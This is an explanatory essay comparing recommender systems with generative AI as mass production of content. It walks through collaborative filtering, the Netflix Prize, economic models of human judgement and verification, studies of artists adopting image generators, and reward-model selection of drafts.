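# Generative AI as mass production of content, and what it leaves for people to contribute

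## From ranking content to producing it

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on a very large number of existing works. Two examples, ChatGPT, which writes text, and Midjourney, which makes pictures, reached a mass public in 2022. For about two decades before that, most people encountered machine learning through recommender systems, which predict how much a person will like each of a set of existing items and rank the items accordingly. These systems determined which film appeared at the top of a Netflix page and which video TikTok played next, but people made the films and videos.

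Generative models make the works themselves, at almost no cost per item, which gives new form to an old question about what is left for people to contribute. The answer depends partly on what ranking systems and generative models do, and the two have a good deal in common, though the similarities aren't obvious.

### How a recommender system works

One way to predict what someone will like is to use detailed descriptions of the items. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of Pandora, an internet radio service whose trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. The alternative is to ignore the content and use only people's behaviour. If Joe likes three films, and the other people who liked those three also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, the system recommends it to Joe. The developers of Tapestry,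 an early system from 1992, named this approach collaborative filtering.

The most successful version gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called factors. The software infers these from past ratings, without anyone deciding beforehand what they stand for. In Netflix's data, Koren and colleagues found that one factor ranged from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads. To predict how much a user will like an item, the system multiplies their matching factors and adds up the results, an operation called the dot product.

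Suppose there are two factors, and the first happens to track how danceable a song is and the second how melancholy it is. A listener has the numbers 0.9 and 0.2. Song A has 1 and 0, and song B has 0.3 and 0.8.

- Song A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.90
- Song B: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.27 + 0.16 = 0.43

The system plays song A first.

Finding the numbers is harder than multiplying them. The software predicts a rating it already knows, measures the error, adjusts both lists of numbers to reduce it, and repeats this across all the known ratings. A penalty on large numbers keeps it from fitting the old ratings so closely that it fails on new ones. Working systems also account for some films usually getting higher ratings than others, and some people usually giving higher ones. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than average and Joe usually gives 0.3 less, then the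 estimate for Joe and *Titanic* starts at 3.9 and is then adjusted for his particular tastes. The method can predict little about an item that nobody has rated yet, which is known as the cold start problem.

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, launched a public contest to predict customers' ratings. It released more than 100 million ratings that about 500,000 anonymous customers had given to more than 17,000 films, and offered $1 million to the first team that could beat its own system by 10 percent. Entries were scored by root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. A system that always missed by exactly one star would score 1. Netflix's system scored 0.9514 and the prize required 0.8563, an improvement of less than a tenth of a star. Tens of thousands of teams downloaded the data. A seven-man team called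 BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which included Koren, Bell and Volinsky, received the prize in September 2009, as Copeland reported in *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009).

Netflix never used the full winning entry. It had adopted two algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest, but its engineers, quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won*, judged that the further gain in accuracy did not justify the effort. Netflix had also moved on to streaming, which gave it much richer data than star ratings. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, describe a service that recorded what each member watched, when and on which device, and which recommendations the member saw and passed over. The paper reports that the recommender influenced about 80 percent of the hours streamed. It had to work fast because a typical member lost interest after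 60 to 90 seconds of choosing. By one measure, personalized rankings also spread viewing across roughly four times as many titles as a single popularity ranking would have.

Social media changed in the same way. Facebook's News Feed selected and ordered friends' posts from its start in 2006, and machine learning gradually took over the selection, as the technology analyst Ben Thompson recounts in his 2022 Stratechery essay *DALL-E, the Metaverse, and Zero Marginal Content*. TikTok selected from every video on its network instead of only friends' posts. In January 2026 the social network X published the code of a feed that replaces hand-written rules with learned predictions, as PPC Land reported in *X exposes algorithm secrets*. A transformer, the type of neural network that also powers chatbots, estimates how likely a user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking a post, replying to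 it or muting its author (listed in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*). X then ranks posts by a weighted combination of these probabilities.

### How a generative model produces something new

A language model also makes predictions, in its case about the next token in a text, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Training takes the model through an enormous quantity of writing and adjusts it step by step so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Stratechery's *Content and Community* quotes a 2025 copyright ruling on the AI company Anthropic, in which Judge William Alsup described this as discovering, by trial and error, statistical relationships among trillions of word fragments.

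The software writes by running the prediction in a loop. After the opening "The rain had stopped by the time she", the model might give "reached" a probability of 0.3 and "got" 0.2 (the figures are invented), and divide the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens. The software picks one, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle. A book chapter takes several thousand turns of this loop, and because of the element of chance, the same request can produce a different chapter each time. Developers usually train the model further before release, often with a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's choices between outputs to score new outputs as people would.

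Many image generators work by removing noise. In training, software adds random noise to a known picture and the model learns to recover the picture, as Thompson explains in a footnote to Stratechery's *The AI Unbundling*. Further training on captioned pictures links this process to language. The finished model can then start from pure noise and a written description, and gradually remove the noise until a new picture remains.

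### The same technique in two different jobs

In both cases the software fills in something missing, either a rating nobody has given yet or a word nobody has written yet. In *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) argue that the newer tools are best understood as prediction, even though writing a poem doesn't look like forecasting. In a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, Goldfarb admitted that when the three published a book on cheap prediction in 2018, he had not anticipated how quickly language and computer code would become prediction problems. He compared prediction to arithmetic. Once computers made arithmetic cheap, people used it for accounting, and then for images, mail and music, which few had thought of as arithmetic.

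Wladawsky-Berger (2025), following the business writers Davenport and High, distinguishes more firmly between analytical AI, which predicts and recommends, and generative AI, which makes content. The distinction is a reasonable account of what the products are for, but it is out of date as an account of how they work, because large recommender systems have begun to work the way chatbots do.

At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, each item in the catalogue now has a short code made of tokens. The first token identifies a broad region of the catalogue and later ones narrow it down, roughly as "smartphone" narrows to a particular phone. The recommender generates these codes token by token, whereas older systems scored a supplied set of candidates. Yang and colleagues report that their software for running such models had been in use for more than nine months, in applications with an average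 of 400 million daily users. In *Gryphon-v2*, Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues (2026) tested a single generative model at Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, in place of more than 15 candidate generators and two stages of ranking. The number of active users rose by 1.41 percent. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes a model that learned from trillions of "behavior tokens", much as a language model learns from words.

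But the Yandex model can only recommend existing songs, because the software constrains the loop so that every completed code points to at least one track already in the catalogue. A song generator has no such constraint and produces a new recording. Two systems can therefore share almost all their mathematics and still do different jobs in the economy. The recommender is part of distribution, since it helps determine which musicians get heard. The generator is part of production, and each track it makes competes with those musicians for the same listeners.

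### From an idea to an audience

Thompson worked out this difference in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. In his account, an idea passes through five stages on its way from one mind to others, and throughout the history of communication, people have removed whichever stage was the bottleneck.

| Stage | What happens | What made it cheap or easy |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Someone has an idea | Nothing yet, in Thompson's account |
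| Substantiation | The idea becomes a text, a picture or a song | Generative AI |
| Duplication | Someone makes copies | The printing press |
| Distribution | The copies reach people | The internet |
| Consumption | People read, watch or listen | Writing, which let an idea reach people who were not there to hear it |

Thompson is interested in bottlenecks because businesses make money from them. His example in the Stratechery essay is newspapers. Readers and advertisers were largely paying for presses and delivery rounds, which few others in a given city had, though newspaper owners believed customers were paying for journalism. When the internet made distribution free, each paper had to compete with every publisher in the world, and advertisers went to platforms that reached customers directly. Thompson thinks it reasonable to expect something similar for businesses that depend on substantiation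 being difficult, for example because most people with an idea for a picture cannot draw it.

This scheme is weakest where it separates the first two stages. Thompson illustrated the essay with Midjourney, and in one case he asked for a slightly open door with light flooding through the crack. He got a door with a line of light down the middle and a literal flood of water. He used the picture anyway because it conveyed the sense of being overwhelmed that he wanted. It is hard to say whose idea the water was. Even a model that follows a one-sentence request perfectly has to choose the composition, the colours and most of the details, such as the kind of door, and a painter would count many of those choices as having ideas.

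In the earlier essay on the image generator DALL-E, Thompson called the result "zero marginal content". Social networks got their material free from their users. He wrote that models now "generate new content from content, at zero marginal cost", and he presented this as the next step beyond TikTok, in which a feed can make the video a person wants instead of finding it.

Lev Manovich, a media theorist at the City University of New York, takes that continuity much further. In *From Recommendations to Generation*, Manovich (2024) draws on his own habits to argue that recommending and generating belong to one paradigm. He almost never searches YouTube. Instead he refreshes the home page, probably hundreds of times a day, to see what it offers. Making images with Midjourney feels the same to him. The supply is also practically endless, and he indicates what he likes while the tool "curates"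 a region of its latent space, the model's internal map of possible images. He is glad that he no longer has to choose every line and colour. He calls this "probabilistic culture", in which people give up some control and are spared many tiring choices, in contrast to an older "deterministic culture" in which they decided everything. He also regards generative AI as a new way of using the web, because the models learned from the pictures, texts and styles that people had put online. Search engines retrieve things from that archive, while generative models synthesise new things from it.

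Manovich concedes that the analogy has limits. Recommendations mostly stay within one medium, so songs lead to more songs, while people use words to direct generators, whatever medium they produce. In a separate article, he presents generative AI as both a continuation of earlier cultural logics and a paradigm of its own.

He seems to be right about the audience. Someone scrolling through a feed where half the videos are machine-made is doing what she did before. He says much less about the people who supply the content. When YouTube recommends a video, its maker may earn something from the view, but when Midjourney generates a picture, the photographers and painters whose work it was trained on have sold nothing. An illustrator can also find clients when a platform recommends her work, and can lose clients who generate pictures instead.

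### How far "mass production" fits

The phrase "mass production" suggests a factory, and the comparison depends on marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit of a good. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an April 2026 essay, explains it with a widget factory. The owner pays fixed costs, such as land and machines, whatever the output, while raw material is a marginal cost because each extra widget needs some. If the factory costs $1,000 and each widget another $10, ten widgets cost $110 each and a thousand cost $11 each. Marginal cost also sets a floor under the price. The owner will keep producing at any price above $10, even while losing money overall, because each sale brings in more than the extra widget costs. When marginal cost is close to zero, the price can fall close to zero too.

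Setting the type for a book cost the same whether the printer made one copy or a thousand, so printers wanted books that would sell in quantity. Thompson argues in the DALL-E essay that they therefore favoured the most widely used dialects, and that this helped standardise Europe's languages.

Like a factory, a generative model requires a large investment before the first customer arrives, in this case for training. But a printer had to recover the cost of a book from copies of that book, while a model's developer recovers the cost of training from everything people ask the model to make, which can all be different. Generating a thousand different songs costs about as much as generating a thousand attempts at one song. The old pressure to find a single product that suits many buyers is therefore much weaker, and models produce varied content in bulk.

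Chatbots tell different people different things, which, as Thompson writes in a 2025 Stratechery essay, is great for getting things done but "useless for creating common ground". Culture can still become more uniform, because generative systems, as Manovich notes, tend to favor common patterns over rare or highly personal ones. That tendency has to do with how models learn, and would persist even if each item were expensive to produce.

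The cost of one more item is also not exactly zero. The analyst Doug O'Laughlin argued in January 2025 that models which reason at length before they answer had brought marginal costs back to an industry that had stopped thinking about them. Thompson replies that the chips will run all day anyway once they are bought, and that the cost to worry about is opportunity cost, because a chip handling one customer's request cannot serve another's. Opportunity cost matters a great deal to a company deciding who gets its scarce computing power, but less to someone who wants an illustration. In 2022, Thompson was paying Midjourney $600 a year, and each additional picture cost him nothing more.

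### Who gains when output is cheap

Economists would ask whether a person's work is a complement to what AI makes cheap or a substitute for it. When something gets cheaper, people want more of its complements, which they use along with it, and less of its substitutes, which do the same job. Cheap cameras, for example, help people who sell film and hurt people who paint portraits. UX Magazine's *AI Brings Cheap Prediction, Expensive Change* summarises Goldfarb's view that AI's complements are computing power, unusual data and human judgement.

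Judgement here means deciding what is worth making, what counts as good and what to do with a result. Generative AI looks much more like a substitute for implementation skill, the ability to carry out a chosen idea by playing, drawing or drafting. But most creative jobs require both, and whether AI replaces or helps a worker can depend on the commission. A composer who writes background music for advertisements sells something that a model also supplies. If she uses the same model to sketch ideas for a film score, it helps her at very low cost. Musicians faced a similar ambiguity with synthesisers and then with streaming.

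In 1971, before software ranked or generated content, the economist and artificial intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up its audience's attention. An abundance of information makes attention scarce, and somebody has to decide how to allocate it. Warren Buffett applied similar reasoning to the media business in a 1991 shareholder letter quoted by Stratechery. He wrote that newspapers and broadcasters were losing their power to set prices because the choice of entertainment had grown while there were still only "500 million American eyeballs and a 24-hour day".

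Recommender systems are one answer to the shortage of time people have for reading, watching and listening. Generative models worsen that shortage by increasing the number of works while people's time stays the same. They also make recommendation harder, because each new track or video has no history of likes and ratings, which collaborative filtering depends on.

There are five broad views on what this leaves for people to contribute. The first is that cheap output makes human judgement more valuable, so people who know what is worth making gain even as the market value of implementation skill falls. The second, opposing view is that machines will take over the selecting as well, once they can predict people's choices well enough. The third is that cheaper tools bring in more makers, and because nobody can tell beforehand which works will succeed, more attempts should yield more good work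 across the culture. The fourth, called dilution, is that each work gets less revenue or attention because the number of works grows faster than demand. The fifth is that human origin, the fact, known or believed by the audience, that a person made the work, will become the scarce good that people pay for.

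## The view that cheap output makes human judgement more valuable

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, the economists who describe generative AI as a form of prediction, have worked out this view in the most detail. They start from the idea that judgement complements prediction. A prediction is worth nothing until someone acts on it, and to act well a person has to know what she wants and how bad each kind of mistake would be. As predictions get cheaper and people use more of them, the ability to decide what to do with them should therefore become more valuable. The same argument applies to finished work. A model that produces forty book covers in a few minutes is most useful to a designer who can tell which one suits the book, or who notices that the real problem is the title.

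### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) defined judgement narrowly, as the work of figuring out what each action would be worth in a given situation. Prediction estimates which situation that is. Textbook decision theory assumes that people already know the worth of every action in every situation and are unsure only of which situation they are in. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb instead assumed that people have to work out these values, which takes time and thought.

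Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a credit card payment. The choice would be easy if the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent. Suppose instead that software puts the chance of fraud at 10 percent (all the figures here are invented). If approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $300 and refusing an honest one costs $50 in lost goodwill, the expected cost is $30 for approving and $45 for refusing, so the bank should approve. If the lost goodwill is only $20, the expected cost of refusing falls to $18, and the bank should refuse. The prediction is the same in both cases, and the decision depends on somebody's view of how much an insulted customer matters.

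In this model, better prediction and better judgement raise each other's value, as long as judgement is not too difficult. If working out the payoffs is so much work that nobody does it, better prediction doesn't help much. The model also assumes that only people can judge. Agrawal and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that AI could not work out what people value, except through simple experiments in closed environments. People who expect machines to take over selection reject this assumption.

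The same year, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found exceptions to their rule. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) concludes that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less valuable. Their slides for a workshop that February set up the case as a choice between a safe action and a risky one. Judgement might reveal a hidden opportunity, which makes the risky action better than it looked, or a hidden cost, which makes it worse.

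A publisher might decline most unusual manuscripts because it can't tell which will sell. An editor who recognises hidden merit can change that decision, but a lawyer who spots a libel risk can't, because the publisher was going to decline the manuscript anyway. If good sales forecasts lead the publisher to accept more unusual books, the lawyer's warnings matter more. The editor matters less, because the forecasts now identify some of the books that only she would have rescued. The paper also shows that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human judgement would have improved them.

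### What *Prediction Machines* missed

The three economists brought these ideas to business readers in their 2018 book, *Prediction Machines*. Goldfarb has admitted that he didn't foresee how soon language and code would become prediction problems. He told Justified Posteriors that the book's examples of disruption leaned on driving and radiology, and that the closest it came to ChatGPT was a discussion of machine translation. Drafting a report and composing a jingle turned out to be prediction tasks, though a reader in 2018 could reasonably have classed them as the human work that follows a prediction. So while the theory holds that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper, it gives little help in telling beforehand which activities will count as judgement.

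Goldfarb now thinks he put the emphasis in the wrong place. For several years he concentrated on advising companies to identify their prediction problems and then look for the data and judgement that would complement the predictions. He paid much less attention to another idea in the book, that people find unexpected uses for anything that becomes cheap. He now suspects this idea was "maybe the biggest one".

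Goldfarb still expects judgement to matter, because machines that work for people have to learn what people want, and people usually leave much of that unsaid. He describes a man who runs AI at a large healthcare organisation. About five years ago the man built tools. Now twenty or more people try to sell him something every week, and he picks one or two. To choose well, he has to know which decisions his colleagues will give up, which they will fight to keep and who has the power to resist. One of the podcast's hosts remarked that this sounded like a good job for an AI. Goldfarb conceded that an AI could do it in principle but thought that was a long way off.

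### The bicycle model

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) rebuilt the theory around tools that help people make things. The title comes from Steve Jobs, who called the computer a bicycle for the mind. They consider someone who repeatedly improves a piece of work, such as a product designer using drafting software or a writer revising a draft, and distinguish three abilities that person needs.

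| Ability | Meaning in the model | Example in writing an article | Effect of a better tool on its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation skill | How much a given effort achieves | Drafting clear sentences | Falls |
| Opportunity judgement | The chance of noticing another improvement worth making | Seeing that the argument needs a counterexample | Rises |
| Payoff judgement | The chance of recognising a successful result and making use of it | Telling whether the new draft does its job | Can rise or fall |

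The simplest version of the model leaves out payoff judgement. In each round there is a probability γ (gamma) that the worker notices something to improve. If she does, she makes the improvement and gains M, which is the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort. She is then back where she began, with the same prospects as before. If she notices nothing, she stops. If V is the value she can expect from the whole process, then

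V = γ(M + V), which rearranges to V = γM / (1 − γ).

Suppose two people each gain 10 from every improvement. One has a γ of 0.5 and makes one improvement on average, so her V is 0.5 × 10 / 0.5 = 10. The other has a γ of 0.8 and makes four on average, so his V is 0.8 × 10 / 0.2 = 40. If a tool raises M to 20 for both of them, their totals double to 20 and 80. The tool has helped them equally in proportion, but the extra value from his stronger habit of noticing what else could be better has risen from 30 to 60. In that sense, the tool has made opportunity judgement more valuable.

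The tool raises M even though the worker puts in less effort. An extra hour of her work adds less than it did without the tool, so she spends fewer hours on each improvement and is still better off. Skilled implementers gain least, because the work the tool does for them would have required less effort from them than from other people. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues solve in full, a worker with half the skill gains twice as much.

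### Why an eye for good work may not gain

Payoff judgement can become more valuable in the same way, but in the paper's general model it doesn't always. In one of the paper's examples, diagnostic software is worth most to physicians who know what to do with the answer, because a more accurate diagnosis is no use to a physician who can't identify a treatment. Payoff judgement is useful only when there is a successful result to recognise, so its value depends on how often attempts succeed. A tool makes success more likely for any given effort, but it also gives people reason to put in less effort, and effort can fall so much that attempts succeed less often.

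Suppose a good draft is worth 100, and one writer recognises and uses 90 percent of her good drafts while another uses only 50 percent of his. If 60 percent of their drafts are good, she gets an average of 54 per draft and he gets 30, a difference of 24. A tool that raises the share of good drafts to 80 percent widens the difference to 32. But the tool might make drafting so easy that both writers put in less effort, and only half their drafts are good. The difference would then be 20, so her better judgement would be worth less than it was before the tool arrived. Both writers might still be right to put in less effort, if the time they save is worth more than the good drafts they lose.

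This fits poorly with the popular version of the view, which holds that taste will be what people have left to sell. Taste, in the sense of recognising good work, is closest to payoff judgement, which doesn't necessarily become more valuable in the model. The ability that always does is closer to restlessness, in which a person looks at an adequate draft and thinks of something else to try.

The paper contains no new data. Agrawal and colleagues look for support in earlier studies, but acknowledge that hardly any separate these abilities. The exception they cite is a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer with the tool, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric, refutation and the quality of their arguments. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity reflects implementation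 and the rest reflects judgement. That is plausible, though rhetoric could just as easily count as implementation. They also cite Otis and colleagues, who found that AI business advice did not help the weakest small firms in a Kenyan study, and Tranchero, who found that data-driven predictions led to more innovation at companies with deeper knowledge of their field. Both results suggest that people need some prior knowledge to make good use of a machine's answer.

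### What the bicycle model takes for granted

The doubling of the gap depends on the assumption, stated in a footnote, that γ is the same with the tool as without it. That suits design software that draws what the designer asks for, but a chatbot can also list a chapter's weaknesses on request. Suppose it raises the less observant worker's γ from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves her colleague's unchanged. With M at 20, their totals become 60 and 80, so the gap shrinks from the initial 30 to 20.

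A tool could also do harm. If the more observant worker comes to rely on it and his γ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, his total is 30, less than the 40 he produced without the tool, even though each improvement is now worth twice as much.

The model also describes one worker at a time and leaves out any fall in the price of her work when everyone else gets the same tool. If a designer's competitors all double their output, clients may pay less for each design. Her judgement could then be as productive as the formula predicts without earning her anything extra.

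Agrawal and colleagues also ask when a machine would do better without a person. An automated system must rely on judgement built in beforehand, which they assume is at best as good as a person's judgement on the job and usually worse. Small shortfalls in judgement compound. If a machine detects improvements three-quarters as often as a person whose γ is 0.8, its γ is 0.6, and it makes 1.5 improvements on average, compared with the person's four. To match her, it would have to gain about 2.7 times as much from each improvement. They infer that better tools may make full automation less likely, because the tools make a person with good judgement more productive while the machine's shortfall stays the same.

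### When checking costs more than making

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect that shortfall to shrink. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) They object that the bicycle model treats the human advantage as fixed, when people are steadily turning their expertise into data that machines can learn from. They think AI agents, which are programs that plan and act with little supervision, will take over much of what Agrawal and colleagues call judgement. In their account, the scarce thing will be verification, which means checking that a result is what somebody wanted and taking responsibility if it isn't.

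Their argument rests on two costs, which in words are:

- Cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

Doubling the computing power halves the cost to automate, but the formula for the cost to verify doesn't include computing power. Verification can take milliseconds, as when a computer rejects faulty code, or years, as when an investor backs a new company. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out. But experts are expensive, and one who works twice as fast for three times the wage costs 50% more for the same work.

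A firm will want to automate a task once a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result only if checking costs less than the task is worth. Catalini and colleagues use these two tests to sort work into four zones.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

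They worry most about the runaway risk zone, where firms have good commercial reasons to use output that nobody has checked, and hidden mistakes pile up. Another AI system used as the checker can have the same blind spots if both systems learned from similar material.

Catalini and colleagues point out that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because people can check them in seconds. An art director can reject a bad illustration at a glance. Longer works and larger batches take more time to check. Listening once to a thousand three-minute songs takes 50 hours, however quickly a model made them. On this account, even if no machine can match the taste of an excellent judge of music, her time limits how much she can judge.

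Catalini and colleagues present a theoretical model and do not estimate either cost. They assume that verification will stay expensive because it takes human time, although they also describe tools that would let an expert check faster.

Their theory fits medicine or software better than entertainment. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports Catalini's forecast that profits will go to companies that "understand the risks and can underwrite them". An unchecked diagnosis can kill a patient, so a hospital will pay for someone to take responsibility for it. A dull song wastes only half a minute of a listener's time, so listeners don't need insurance and mostly want help finding a better song.

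### What becomes scarce in media

Doug Shapiro, who writes the media-business newsletter *The Mediator*, reaches a similar view by thinking about prices. *What If All Media is Marketing?* describes a pattern he finds in markets from share trading to digital photography. When a product becomes cheap to make, many newcomers enter the market and prices fall. With so many cheap alternatives, customers become more sensitive to price, even for distinctive products, and they shift their spending to complements that are still scarce.

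A company that sells hot dog buns, for example, has a reason to push the price of hot dogs down to their marginal cost, the lowest it will go. The marginal cost of a song or a video is roughly zero. Shapiro concludes that most content will stop making a profit and serve as advertising for something else.

Shapiro's main example is music. He assumes that the owner of a $10 CD plays its 45 minutes about 20 times, which works out at 67 cents per hour of listening. He puts Spotify's revenue at 4 to 8 cents per hour. The average ticket price for the 100 biggest tours has more than tripled since 2000. These trends fit his account, but ticket prices could have risen for other reasons, and he doesn't try to separate them. He also relies on the musician being able to sell the complement, and a songwriter who never performs has no tour to advertise.

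His argument only partly supports the judgement view, because concert tickets and merchandise are not forms of judgement. It implies that something scarce will gain value, and judgement is one of several candidates. Shapiro's *Media Mental Model*, updated in June 2026, lists curation as a likely point of control, along with distribution, intellectual property, customer data, community and proof that a person made the work. He labels this a prediction and does not say which will matter most.

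In journalism, the work that gains value as AI produces more content may be closer to judgement. The Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI* argues that once articles become a commodity, value moves to the processes that produce them, such as finding and verifying stories.

The recent past is less encouraging for people who are good at selecting content. Shapiro (2026) writes in *Coordination is King* that almost all the value created in media over the past five to ten years went to companies that distribute content, such as YouTube, TikTok and Spotify. Companies that own or package content have mostly stagnated or declined. These include record labels and publishers, and a large part of their work is deciding which artists and authors to back. Abundance does seem to have made selection valuable, but much of the reward went to the owners of recommender systems.

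### Artists who adopted image generators

If judgement matters more when execution takes little effort, artists who are good at choosing should benefit more from image generators than artists who are not. Zhou and Lee looked for signs of this on a large art-sharing website in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, published in March 2024. They followed more than 53,000 artists, including about 5,800 they identified as having adopted image generators. They compared how the work of these adopters and the other artists changed over time, so that lasting differences between the groups would cancel out.

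Adopters posted about 7 extra pictures in the month they adopted the tools and 15 extra in the month after. Their output then fell, but stayed higher than before adoption. Other users also liked the pictures more. Before adoption, about 2 percent of views led someone to mark the picture as a favourite, compared with 3 percent by the sixth month.

When artists adopted generative AI, the subjects of their pictures became more alike on average, although the most unusual subjects became slightly more unusual. Visual style became more conventional even in the most unusual pictures. Artists who found more novel subjects tended to win more favourites, whether or not their earlier work had been original. Zhou and Lee infer that success with these tools depends on having ideas and filtering what the model produces.

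This is roughly what the judgement view predicts, but the evidence is indirect. The link between novel subjects and favourites is a correlation. The website also shows only the pictures that artists chose to post. Without the ones they threw away, nobody can tell whether the successful artists were better at filtering or started with better ideas.

A follow-up study by Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, is harder to reconcile with the view. They studied 31,076 creators between August 2021 and December 2023, reduced each picture to a description of its subject, and placed the descriptions in a mathematical space where similar subjects are close together. They then drew the tightest boundary around everything a group had made, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. The pictures on the boundary have the group's most unusual subjects.

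After Stable Diffusion, a free image generator that users could modify, became popular in late 2022, AI users produced more of these boundary pictures than comparable artists who did not use AI. Zhou and colleagues calculated that if the AI users had made no more pictures than the others, their average lead of 2.2 percent would have been a deficit of 2.1 percent. AI users found more new subjects because they made more attempts, although each attempt was less likely to succeed. The researchers think AI users had become less selective and deliberate. After adjusting for volume, they found no sign that artists using AI had better ideas than artists working alone.

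In a large experiment by Ju and Aral (2025), which Catalini and colleagues cite, people working with AI each produced 50 percent more written work. The quality of the text rose, but their work became much more alike.

If easier execution makes careful choice more valuable, people have a reason to choose more carefully, but the average adopter on the art website seems to have done the opposite. This may reflect the website more than the value of judgement. Most of its users are hobbyists, who lose very little by posting a weak picture, whereas a publisher who backs a weak novel loses money. The boundary also measures only how unusual a subject is, so it would miss an artist with a superb eye for conventional landscapes.

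Some adopters stayed selective. Artists who had already explored a wide range of subjects before they took up AI hardly increased their output. They kept finding new subjects at about the same rate, and Zhou and colleagues think this may be because the artists still worked as deliberately as before.

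## The view that machines will do the selecting too

Software was doing much of the selecting long before anyone advised writers and musicians to fall back on their taste. According to Monash Lens' *Entertainment v culture*, critics, friends, experts and advertisers once steered people towards films and records. By 2015, Netflix's recommender influenced most of what its members watched. People who switch from making things to choosing them are therefore taking up work that software has done for about twenty years.

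So far, though, recommenders have mostly chosen from what people have already made. A streaming service would like to give each subscriber exactly what she wants, but films cost so much that it has to make a few with wide appeal. The Monash article describes a hypothetical subscriber who picks a genre, some plot devices and a leading actor from a set of menus, and gets a new film five minutes later. If films became cheap enough to generate, there could be "7.6 billion individual blockbusters". A service with a detailed record of her viewing could even make these choices for her.

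If machines also did the selecting, no person would do the work of an editor or a producer. A generator would make many versions of a film, a second model would predict which one a subscriber would like best, and the service would show it to her. Whether she finished it or gave up after ten minutes would become data for the next round.

### How software scores something nobody has seen

Collaborative filtering can't make the prediction, because a new film has no history of ratings. A reward model can, because it works from the content itself. To train one, developers show people pairs of outputs and record which of the two they prefer. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for ranking things that people had compared in pairs:

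Chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is A's score minus B's, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, A's chance is 50 percent. A difference of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88 percent. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score would not change the chances.

During training, the software compares the model's scores with people's choices. If people preferred story A to story B, it adjusts the model to raise A's score relative to B's. The adjustment is large if the scores implied only a 30 percent chance that people would prefer A, and very small if they implied a 95 percent chance. After training on thousands of pairs, the model can score a story that nobody has compared with another.

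The simplest way to use such a scorer is best-of-n selection, in which a generative model makes n drafts and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose the appeal of a model's drafts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. With a perfect scorer, the best of ten drafts will be about 1.54 points better than the average draft, and readers would prefer a draft that good to an average one 82 percent of the time. The best of a hundred will be about 2.5 points better, so making ten times as many drafts adds less than one point.

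An imperfect scorer captures only part of this gain. If its scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the drafts' real appeal (1 would be perfect and 0 useless), the advantage of the top-scoring draft of ten shrinks to about 0.3 points, and readers would prefer it only 58 percent of the time. Generating a thousand drafts would raise that only to 66 percent. Large batches also exaggerate the scorer's biases. If it overrates long sentences, the draft it picks from a thousand will probably have a lot of them.

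*LitBench* (2025) tested this kind of selection on fiction, using stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts. Small reward models trained on 43,000 pairs of stories predicted readers' preferences better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose models without special training for the task. A further test with human readers confirmed that the reward models could also pick out better stories among those a language model had written.

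A single score favours the majority. Suppose 60 percent of readers prefer a happy ending and 40 percent a sad one. The happy version will score about 0.4 points higher, so best-of-n will choose it every time, and the 40 percent will never get the ending they prefer. A recommender could fix this by predicting a separate score for each reader, which makes combining one with a generator attractive to platforms.

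### Can software learn judgement?

The judgement view assumes that only people can work out what they value. The economist Andrea Prat questioned this in a published comment on the theory behind *Prediction Machines*. As Goldfarb described it to Justified Posteriors, Prat argued that with enough data, software can learn to predict judgement too. For example, software could use several thousand past decisions about doubtful payments to estimate how much weight the bank's staff give to losing an insulted customer's goodwill, even if nobody had written it down. The staff would then "move up the stack" to decisions that software can't yet predict.

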